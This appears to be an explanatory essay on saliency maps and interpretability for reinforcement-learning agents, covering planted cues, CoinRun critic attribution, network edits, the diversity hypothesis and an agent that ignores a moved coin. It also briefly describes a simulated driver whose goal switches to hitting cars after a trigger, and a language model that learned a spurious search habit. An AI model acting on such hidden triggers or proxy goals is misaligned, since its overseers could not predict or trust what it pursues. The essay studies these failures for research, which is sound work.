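A planted cue can be much easier to detect from behaviour if it stops being correct. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, added a symbol to the screen showing the previous action and trained agents to imitate an expert. An expert often repeats its last action, so the symbol helps predict the next one. But when the agent plays, the symbol shows the agent's own last action, even if that was a mistake. In Pong, agents with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than agents without it, but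 scored worse when they played. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used the same cue in 15 Atari games, and agents trained by ordinary imitation scored lower with it in all 15. The average score in Q*bert fell from 8,646 to 3,597, but in Freeway it fell only from 22.4 to 22.1, a difference too small to notice by watching.

In all three games that Greydanus and colleagues used, the overfit agents' maps were bright over the hint pixels, while the control agents' maps were bright over objects in the game. The researchers compared the maps visually and did not measure how much of the saliency fell on the hints. The agents learned only to copy actions, so the experiment provides evidence about actor maps but does not test critic maps.

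The study doesn't report an obvious further test, scrambling the hints during play, which should make an overfit agent play badly but leave a control agent unaffected. This leaves a small gap in the argument. Greydanus and colleagues wanted the experiment to show that the maps reflect what an agent really uses, but they infer that the overfit agents used the hints only from how they trained them and from the maps themselves. The agents are unlikely to have ignored such an easy answer. Still, their maps also highlighted the ball in some frames, and only an intervention could show how much they depended on the hints.

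### The test on students

The researchers also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each viewing, they answered "Which agent has a more robust strategy?" A student who spotted the overfit agent should have chosen the control agent.

| | Control agent (correct) | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
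|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

Eleven students chose correctly from the video alone, and 18 did with the maps. This is a real improvement, but a net change of seven people is limited evidence that the maps helped. Everyone also saw the video alone first, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the gain could have come from a second look.

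When asked what the overfit agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% of the students named the ball after the plain video, and 67.7% named the hint pixels after the video with maps. Only 18 students called the control agent more robust, so at least three of the 21 who named the hint pixels understood what the map showed but did not draw the intended conclusion from it. For the control agent, the share naming the ball dropped from 41.9% to 32.3% with maps. The researchers think this was because the maps showed the agent tracking several objects at once.

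### Cues that nobody planted

The experimenters knew where the cue was, so their result shows that a map can expose a false cue to someone who already knows about it. The survey suggests that a map can sometimes also expose one to people who don't. In the 2017 workshop version, the experimenters call the example "contrived".

Better evidence on unknown cues comes from image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a planted signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). When the signal was known, saliency maps could confirm that a classifier relied on the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. To imitate a search for an unknown signal, the researchers compared maps of affected and normal classifiers on images without the signal.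 These maps didn't reliably show which classifiers were affected. Maps could also suggest that a classifier relied on a signal it didn't use.

They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not heard about possible false signals. Even among those who had, there was evidence of a benefit only when the signal was visible, and only for a method that tests how much the output depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to evaluate explanation methods when the signal is unknown and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

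Greydanus and colleagues' students had an easier task than these participants. The hints were in every frame, so the students couldn't miss them by looking at the wrong images. They also had a control agent to compare with, which someone investigating a single trained agent usually doesn't have. The position of the hints probably helped too. Nothing at the top of a Breakout screen is useful for deciding where to move the paddle, so a bright patch there looks wrong. If the cue had been the colour of a brick, an equally bright patch on that brick could have looked like a sign of good play.

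### A wrong cue and a wrong goal

An agent relies on a wrong cue when it chooses actions based on information that is only accidentally tied to the right action. It pursues a wrong goal when it competently brings about something other than what its designers wanted.

Suppose a lamp has always hung over the blue door in the earlier example of the robot with two doors. A robot that finds the blue door by looking for the lamp relies on a wrong cue, and it gets lost if someone switches off the lamp. Its actor map reveals the problem because it is bright over the lamp. The robot that learned to take the left door has a wrong goal instead, and its map can look just like that of a robot with the correct goal.

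The overfit Breakout agent has the first problem. The hints lead it to make expert moves, and without them it would presumably play badly rather than pursue something else. The hints are also a poor candidate for a goal, because no move brings the agent closer to them.

The lamp case is less clear-cut. If someone moves the lamp over the red door, the robot will go through the red door, whether it was using the lamp to find the blue door or simply heading for the lamp. If a goal is only the best summary of behaviour, the robot has the goal of reaching the lamp, so following the wrong cue counts as having the wrong goal.

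A cue can also determine which goal an agent pursues. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), researchers built a simulated driver that switched from normal driving to trying to hit other cars after a trigger event, and asked participants to identify the trigger from four options. A saliency map that highlighted the trigger would help them identify it, but they would have to watch the driving to learn what the trigger does.

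### Training agents to use the right pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used saliency maps during training. Their method computes a gradient-based map of the critic's action-value, keeps only the brightest pixels as a mask M, and adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

L_C = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

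The penalty is small if the critic gives the same estimate when it is given only the bright pixels. This pushes the critic to depend on those pixels alone. In a second task, the network must predict the mask from an altered copy of the frame, such as one blended with a random photograph. This encourages it to find the important pixels whatever the background.

They trained agents against a fixed background on five simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk, then replaced the background, the ground and the shadows with video. The average return was 126 for the unmodified actor-critic agent, 362 with the penalty alone, 375 with mask prediction alone and 747 with both. The best earlier method they tested averaged 468.

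These agents clearly depended less on their surroundings, but the method assumes that the early maps are reasonably good. If a critic had learned to read the hint pixels, its saliency map would be brightest there, and the penalty would reward it for ignoring everything else. The method also wouldn't correct a wrong goal, since an agent can look at exactly the relevant objects and still head for the wrong one.

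Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead made the target map from records of where human players looked, and trained each imitator's last convolutional layer to be most active in those places. When the screen showed the previous action, these imitators scored an average of 27% higher than ordinary ones. But in 11 of the 15 games, they still scored lower than ordinary imitators that never saw the cue.

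Planted cues also work on language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added a tag resembling a web-index reference to the factual questions only. After training, they gave the model school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%. Because the model still solved most of the problems, it seems to have learned a wrong cue for when to search rather than a wrong goal.

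Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the search habit, much as Greydanus and colleagues could not identify their overfit agents by watching them. Yang and colleagues needed no saliency map because they could add or remove the tag and count the searches, but they too already knew which cue to remove. With another cue, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the cued training examples were factual questions and was largely absent at 70%, though they ran each condition only once. Penalizing each search that a second language model judged unnecessary reduced the effect of the cues to nearly zero.

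## What a CoinRun critic responds to

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent with no planted cue. They used attribution to find which on-screen objects raised or lowered the critic's forecast. They then tested two of their findings by editing the network's weights and counting how often the agent failed.

### The game and the network

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin at the right end. On the way it must avoid stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed just by memorising a few routes.

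The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel frame at a time and has no memory. Two squares in the top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so a single frame shows whether it is rising or falling. Anything the agent uses to choose its next move has to be in the current frame. This avoids a difficulty with Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent, which could carry information about the ball over from earlier frames.

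The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The last layer outputs nine action logits and one value, so the actor and critic share everything before it. Hilton and colleagues trained the network for about two billion time steps with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

The only reward in the game is a fixed bonus for the coin. If the bonus counts as 1, an agent that collects the coin after T steps has a return of γ^T, and an agent that never collects it has a return of 0. The critic therefore estimates

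V(s) = E[γ^T · 1(coin collected)]

where the last factor is 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor is 0.999, which is a very slight discount, so the researchers read V as a time-discounted probability of completing the level. It isn't quite the chance of success. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 51 steps gives V = 0.95, and so does a 95% chance of a coin immediately ahead. An object can raise V by making success more likely or just by showing that the end is near.

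The critic was trained to predict V, the discounted probability of reaching the coin, but it may not recognise the coin itself. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so V is also the discounted probability of reaching the end. A critic could in principle estimate that without detecting coins.

### From channels to objects

Hilton and colleagues attributed V to the activations of the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, rather than to pixels. They used integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at ten points on a path from all-zero activations to the actual ones. This gives one number for each channel at each position in the image. When the activations are all zero, V is of the same order as the critic's average forecast. A positive attribution is "good news" because it raises the forecast from there, and a negative one is "bad news".

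Thirty-two maps per frame are too many to read, and the channels come without names. The researchers therefore collected attributions from a few thousand frames into a large table M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They approximated this table by a product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of channels, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. The technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in W or H, so groups can only add to each other, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts and entered these as separate rows. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most to V.

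The researchers named each group by looking at the patches of game frames that activated it most strongly. They labelled one group "coin", another "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "enemy moving left". Their interface gives each group its own colour and overlays a recording of play with highlights showing what raises or lowers the critic's value estimate.

The colours make the labels look more reliable than they are. The patches that activate a group most strongly are extreme cases, so most of them may contain coins even if the group gives coins only a small weight. One group in the interface is labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All its example patches contain buzzsaws, but during play it often responds to platforms without them. The coin group also responds to the speed square in the corner when it shows the agent moving right at full speed.

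The interface helped the researchers reconstruct individual failures. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers say they cherry-picked these cases, and unlucky sampling of actions often contributed to the failures.

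### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

To find errors in the critic, Hilton and colleagues looked for moments when its forecasts and the course of the game disagreed. They used generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the surprises that follow a given moment, with later ones counting for less:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the surprise at one step and λ is 0.95. If V rises from 0.95 to 0.98 and returns to 0.95 on the next frame with no reward, δ at the middle frame is about −0.03. A large total means that something unexpected happened in the game or that the forecast was inaccurate.

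The search found a frame in which V jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The background contained a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall, and the researchers concluded that the network had misidentified it as a coin. In another frame, V dropped from 94% to 85%. The agent's character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the network had apparently misidentified it as a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the main effect came from the agent.

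The false coin is relevant to the agent's goal because it suggests that something coin-like can raise the forecast when the agent is no closer to a coin. However, the shape was next to a wall, as real coins are. The rise in the forecast may have needed both, and painting out first the shape and then the wall would test this. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the agent would have headed for the false coin.

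The map of the false buzzsaw was also hard to read. Most groups had a lot of both positive and negative attribution, and much of the remaining attribution belonged to none of the groups. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but they suggest that unusual frames have little influence on the groups because every frame counts equally when the groups are formed. This is a limitation when looking for errors, since errors are likely to be found on unusual frames.

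### Blinding the agent to one hazard

If a group of channels really is how the network detects buzzsaws, an agent without that group should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the group's signal. With v as the group's direction in the space of 32 channels, they multiplied the weights by

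P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activation lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Because each group was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting that channel.

They made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on 10,000 levels with buzzsaws that were invisible but still deadly. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, broken down by what the agent ran into.

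| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit raised the number of failures caused by buzzsaws from 37 levels to 1,276 and changed little else. The second raised the number caused by left-moving enemies from 16 levels to 469. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97, though enemies can change direction.

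This is much stronger evidence than the maps, because it could easily have come out differently. If the "buzzsaw" group had been detecting the edges of platforms, its map might still have looked sensible on many frames, but the edited agent would have missed jumps, and those failures would have appeared in the last column. An edit that merely damaged the network would have increased the failures in every column. The researchers also counted failures instead of judging pictures by eye.

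The edits avoid an objection to blurring and masking too. The game and its images stay as they were, so the edited network only ever receives frames that the game can produce. (The signals inside the network may still be unlike any that occurred in training.)

The edits also connect the critic's map to the actor. The researchers found the groups from their effect on V, but the actor controls the agent's movements. The two share the edited layer, so both lose the signal, and failures such as steering into a buzzsaw show that the actor had been using the signal.

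The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that full blindness would. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities began to suffer. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the group in their interface. The coin and the wall were redundant in the same way in the toy critic. A change in behaviour after an edit is good evidence that the agent uses the feature, but because of such redundancy, the agent may also use a feature whose removal changes nothing.

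Neither edit removed the coin. An agent has to avoid buzzsaws whether it is seeking the coin or the end of the level, so the results fit both goals equally well. On ordinary levels, even blinding the agent to coins would not show which goal it has, because an agent heading for the end would still collect the coin, and an agent seeking the coin might use the wall to find it. Separating the two goals requires moving the coin, as Langosco and colleagues later did.

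### When the sign is unexpected

Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, as one would expect, but there were exceptions. On one frame, the buzzsaw group had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it, which makes little sense if the sign of an attribution shows whether buzzsaws are good or bad for the agent.

Hilton and colleagues' best guess is collinearity, which means that inputs vary together so closely that the data can't determine their separate weights. Nearby pixels vary together, and so do the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose that V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could equally well add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

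If a critic gives the coin weight a and the wall weight b, training requires only that a + b = 2. The table adds a third critic, which satisfies this condition without using the coin.

| Weights (coin, wall) | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0, 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics predict the same value on every frame that shows both the coin and the wall. A saliency map of the second critic would label the wall "bad news", even though a wall in this game is a sign that the coin is close. The wall's negative weight offsets an overly large weight on the coin, so it isn't evidence that the agent dislikes walls.

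In this example, attribution describes the network accurately. The critics are weighted sums, so integrated gradients from a frame with neither object returns exactly the weights a and b. But unless something in training forced the weights to take these values, we can't conclude that the critic treats the wall as a bad sign just because the wall lowers its output.

Training on levels where the coin and the wall are apart would force a critic to distinguish them. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, it later collected coins placed anywhere. When the coin is always at the end, the third critic does as well as the others.

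In principle, a researcher could read a and b off the attributions and use them to predict what would happen if the coin moved. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts, lists a version of this: whether someone could build on Hilton and colleagues' techniques to predict the failure that Langosco and colleagues found by moving the coin. A prediction from V would still apply only to the critic, because the actor has its own weights on the shared features.

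### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues could readily find channels with a clear meaning only in the third convolutional layer. This layer locates objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. Earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised a few combinations of colours, which is enough in a game with few visual patterns. Later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to interpret.

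This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually learn interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They argue for "only if" on the grounds that a network trained on too little variety doesn't need to learn features that generalise, and features that don't generalise are unlikely to mean anything to a person. They are less sure of the "if" part. Diversity can't guarantee interpretable features, because a feature must also be useful for the task, but they expect it to be enough in most cases.

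To test the idea, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers scored the eight groups found in each network, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. A group scored well if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and its effect on the value made sense. The table averages the two networks and the four sets of scores.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
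|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so these differences could not be seen in the training scores. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent advanced, and the features concentrated on irrelevant background objects. The researchers took this to mean that the network had memorised how many steps were left in each level. A critic that has done this can predict the reward from the coin almost perfectly by recognising the background.

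Overall, interpretability and generalisation rise together, but not at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at unseen levels while their features became no easier to interpret. Nearly all the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels.

The researchers call the scoring subjective and noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5% and the other 8.75%. They could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on from how smoothly its value rose. They stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

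The interpretability scores also partly measured whether a feature was sensible. A group that responded to background scenery lost marks because scenery should not affect the value, even though a person can easily understand that a network is using a particular hill to track how far the agent has got. A network that has memorised its levels will almost inevitably score badly under this rule, which may account for some of the link between interpretability and generalisation.

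One of the researchers' experiments also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen channel, a technique that works well on photograph classifiers, but got only featureless clouds of colour. Retraining on a much more visually varied version of the game, with randomly generated characters and objects, made no noticeable difference. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, since even the more varied game could be solved with simple visual shortcuts.

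No direct test of the hypothesis seems to have appeared by October 2026, though two later studies bear on it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could understand single units in nine image networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Units in networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to understand than units in those trained on one million. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a larger collection may not be more diverse in the ways that matter, and a million photographs may already be diverse enough.

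Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from two successive frames, using about a million steps of play by a trained agent. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Always guessing the average reward would give a mean squared error of 0.92, while his two main networks had errors of 0.046 and 0.038.

The two networks seemed to have learned what earns reward, so Filan looked inside them for the distance between the agent and the coin. He fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a layer's activations. In the first network, the probe on the best layer cut the error by only about a third compared with an untrained network, and by just over half when he used only frames with the coin in view. He also took 16 pairs of frames in which the agent reached a coin on the ground and edited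 them so that it jumped up to a coin above its head. The predicted reward should have stayed at 10, but it fell to an average of 0.15 in one network and 0.3 in the other. The second network also predicted rewards of 40 or more, on average, for images of random noise.

Filan sees this as a problem for the assumption that networks represent the features a person would use. It does not necessarily refute the diversity hypothesis. His data came from 9,925 episodes, so they covered at most that many levels, and at that number Hilton and colleagues found only about two-thirds of features interpretable. The levels also varied in layout but never placed a coin above the agent's head, so the data were arguably diverse in objects but not in the relation between agent and coin. This defence is a little too easy, however, because unless someone specifies the levels of abstraction in advance, almost any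 uninterpretable feature can be blamed on a lack of diversity at its own level of abstraction. Hilton and colleagues leave the precise definition of "level of abstraction" as an open question.

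## A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin

On an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is beside a wall at the end, so a critic that relies on the coin can make the same predictions as one that relies on the wall. Likewise, an actor heading for the coin takes the same route as one heading for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and their agent usually ran past it. They then examined the critic and found that it and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin.

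### Moving the coin

They used the Procgen version of the game, where the only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Like Hilton and colleagues' agent, theirs had no memory. Its actor and critic shared convolutional layers, followed by separate layers for each. The researchers trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

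For the test, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The result held across several random seeds.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun with the coin on the far right, so the researchers didn't have to change the training levels to get this result. Hilton and colleagues' agent therefore trained under the same ambiguity.

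Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss a moved coin and run on to the end, and larger percentages reduced these failures further. If the 2% applies to all 100,000 training levels, that is 2,000 levels. So few can make a difference because getting the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward in the other 98,000.

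The researchers show these results in a graph, without percentages. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), described the same experiment. One commenter there read the graph as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often, so the improvement may have had a drawback.

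An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often the agent would have touched a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicts. "Ignores the coin" is therefore a slight exaggeration. Seeing the coin changed how the agent moved, though not necessarily because the coin attracted it.

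Two other groups got the same basic result. Shah and colleagues built their own version of the test with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory, and averaged their results over ten random seeds. Their agent went to the end of the level after training only with coins there, although they say the videos they show of it are cherry-picked. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same number of levels and training steps. Its agent ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

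That 2023 paper also tested a simple script that moves right and jumps at random, and the script collected 55.50% of the moved coins. The paper's own method for correcting the agent's goal reached 65.42%, "a more than two-fold improvement" over the standard agent, so the standard agent must have collected less than a third. It may have collected fewer than the script because a trained agent jumps over more coins. Since an agent can collect over half the coins without seeking any, the collection rate alone is a poor measure of an agent's goal.

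The picture of the agent with the coin behind it is also weaker evidence than it looks that the agent isn't seeking coins. In Hilton and colleagues' version of the game, the agent is always in the middle of the screen, so a coin never appeared in the left half during training, and their network's coin detector barely responded there. An agent that passes a coin and doesn't turn back may not be seeking coins, or it may be unable to recognise one on that side. Passing a coin that was in plain view ahead is stronger evidence.

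### What raises the critic's forecast

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic responded to the coin or to the end of the level by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Ordinary levels can't separate the two explanations because the coin is always at the end.

| | Coin in view | No coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| End of the level | ordinary levels | only if the coin has moved |
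| Earlier in the level | only if the coin has moved | ordinary levels |

The critic's average value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Hilton and colleagues' collinearity problem left open several combinations of weights on the coin and the wall. This critic appears to put all its weight on the end of the level and none on the coin.

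The critic's clearest error is its high forecast at the end of a level with no coin. The agent will earn nothing there, so the correct forecast is close to 0. The critic's weak response to coins placed earlier in the level is harder to judge. A critic should forecast what its own agent will earn, and this agent often misses those coins, so the weak response is partly accurate.

An effect that isn't significant may still exist. These are also averages, so the coin could raise the critic's forecast on some images and lower it on others. But the end of the level had a large effect on the same scale, so the forecasts did have room to change.

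The researchers then made saliency maps to see which features at the end of the level raised the value. They took the gradient of V with respect to each pixel, averaged it over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest value and smoothed the result. They ignored the gradient's sign because, as in Hilton and colleagues' study, it was often hard to interpret. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, on training levels and on levels with moved coins. Coins, enemies and buzzsaws stood out only occasionally.

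Langosco and colleagues write that the maps alone show only that the wall appears more important to the agent than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

That caution is justified because each map is divided by its own maximum, so the coin's brightness can't be compared between frames. More seriously, a gradient can miss a feature that another feature makes redundant, as it did in the toy critic. The network could similarly depend on a coin that appears dim next to a bright wall.

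The comparison of average values doesn't have this weakness, because it includes images that show the coin without the end of the level. It therefore provides most of the evidence that the critic doesn't rely on the coin. The maps add the suggestion that the critic recognises the end of the level by the wall.

### Through the end wall

On ordinary levels and on levels with a moved coin, an agent whose goal is to reach the wall and an agent whose goal is just to go right both end up against the wall. Where the agent ends up therefore doesn't distinguish the two goals, though a critic whose value estimate is highest at the wall might suggest the first.

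Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent continued past that point.

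The agent never stopped in 114 passes, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%, if the passes are independent. The researchers conclude that the actor pursues "move right" while the critic's proxy goal is "move to the wall". A critic's proxy goal is the goal an agent would have if it sought out the states that the critic rates most highly.

The result is very good evidence against the idea that the agent aims to stay near the wall and can recognise it from either side. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the agent runs towards any wall it sees ahead. Such an agent might be carried through the wall and then fail to recognise it from the other side, because the end wall was never behind the agent in training.

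The test also leaves open whether the agent wants to go right or to reach the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". Walking through the wall is consistent with this, since opening the wall arguably moves the end further right. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left, would distinguish the two goals, if the agent could still play it competently. Langosco and colleagues first wrote that the agent's behaviour with a moved coin "demonstrates" that it learned to move right, but changed this to "suggests" in a later version of their paper.

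Running right might also be a habit rather than a goal. The researchers compared the agent and fixed-rule explanations from their definition only on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led straight to the place where the goal used to be, the agent explanation made it about 8 million times more probable than the fixed-rule explanation did. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the fixed-rule explanation made it more probable. There is no such figure for CoinRun, and "go right and deal with whatever is in the way" is close enough to a fixed rule that the answer isn't obvious. I would still call running right a goal, in the loose sense of the best summary of behaviour, because the agent overcomes varied obstacles to keep doing it.

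### Why the actor and critic learned different proxies

Suppose a level is a flat corridor with no obstacles, and a coin worth 1 is d steps to the right. An agent that runs straight to it has V = γ^d. If the agent first takes one step in some direction and then runs to the coin, the action-values are

Q(right) = γ^d
Q(stay) = γ^(d+1)
Q(left) = γ^(d+2)

Going right is the best action at every distance, so the actor can choose perfectly without estimating d or detecting the coin or the wall. The critic needs some estimate of d to predict the return, and a wall that stands at the end of every level is a good sign that d is small. In a real level the actor has to detect hazards, but it still doesn't need to detect the coin.

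Garcin and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they trained PPO agents in Procgen with separate networks for the actor and critic. Compared with the features of a shared network, the actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. Their measure of how easily consecutive frames can be told from unrelated ones fell by 96% for the actor and rose by 324% for the critic.

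They also argue that the most compact representation for an actor keeps only the information needed to choose the best action. In their example, an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line needs only two internal states. By the same reasoning, a CoinRun actor could represent frames from the start and end of a level identically if the best action in both is to jump right. The actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent shared convolutional layers, so they couldn't specialise as fully, but their separate later layers could still use the shared features differently.

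The critic did influence what the actor learned. Generalised advantage estimation gives the critic's prediction error k steps ahead a weight of (γλ)^k, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95 in this experiment. The coin's reward has a weight of about 0.35 twenty steps before the agent reaches the coin and about 0.07 fifty steps before, so for most of a level the actor learned mainly from whether its moves raised the critic's forecast.

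In training, moving right almost always led to higher forecasts from the critic, so the actor could learn to move right without learning what the forecasts depended on. This fits the researchers' description of the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". It also explains how the actor's behaviour and the critic's forecasts could diverge at the permeable wall. That was the first place where moving right permanently lowered the forecast, and the critic could no longer change the actor's behaviour because training was over.

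Someone who inferred this agent's goal from its critic would correctly conclude that it wasn't the coin, but would wrongly predict that the agent would stay at the wall. The reverse error is also possible because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value function. Finding that a critic responds to the right object therefore wouldn't show that the agent pursues it.

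This applies to agents whose actor chooses the action directly. A deep Q-network's behaviour can't conflict with its value estimates in this way, but a saliency map of one estimate still doesn't show how the estimates for different actions compare.

### A goal with no pixels

A saliency map could show the critic's proxy, a wall, because it occupies part of the screen, but not the actor's proxy, "move right", because no simple feature of the image, such as a yellow coin, corresponds to it. jbkjr and Langosco call "move right" an action space proxy, meaning that the agent has substituted a pattern of actions for the reward.

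To see what this does to a map, take an actor that favours going right unless a buzzsaw is just ahead:

z_right = 2 − 3b

Here b is 1 if there is a buzzsaw ahead and 0 if there isn't. The 2 is the agent's standing preference for going right, and none of the methods can assign it to a pixel. Its gradient is 0, and blurring or masking any part of the image leaves it unchanged. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference between the output and a baseline output, and the 2 cancels because it is in both. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns it to the network's constant terms.

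This actor's saliency map is blank on a clear stretch of the level and highlights a buzzsaw when one appears. The map shows what interrupts the agent's run, but not its direction. An agent seeking the coin would have to avoid the same buzzsaw, so both agents could produce the same map on that frame.

When no candidate object is bright in a saliency map, the agent may have a directional goal, but the map could also be blank for other reasons, such as two redundant objects hiding each other's effects. A dark coin is therefore hardly evidence that the actor wants to go right, though a bright coin would have been some evidence that it used the coin. Langosco and colleagues report maps of the critic only, but this argument suggests that maps of the actor would not have settled what its goal was.

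The preference does appear in the actor's output on a clear frame, which these maps leave out. For the toy actor, that output is 2, and integrated gradients from the clear frame to one with a buzzsaw gives −3 for the buzzsaw. A researcher could report the clear-frame output for every action, or average the action probabilities over many frames, and see that "right" is highest. This check is useful, but it shows what the agent usually does, which one can also learn by watching it.

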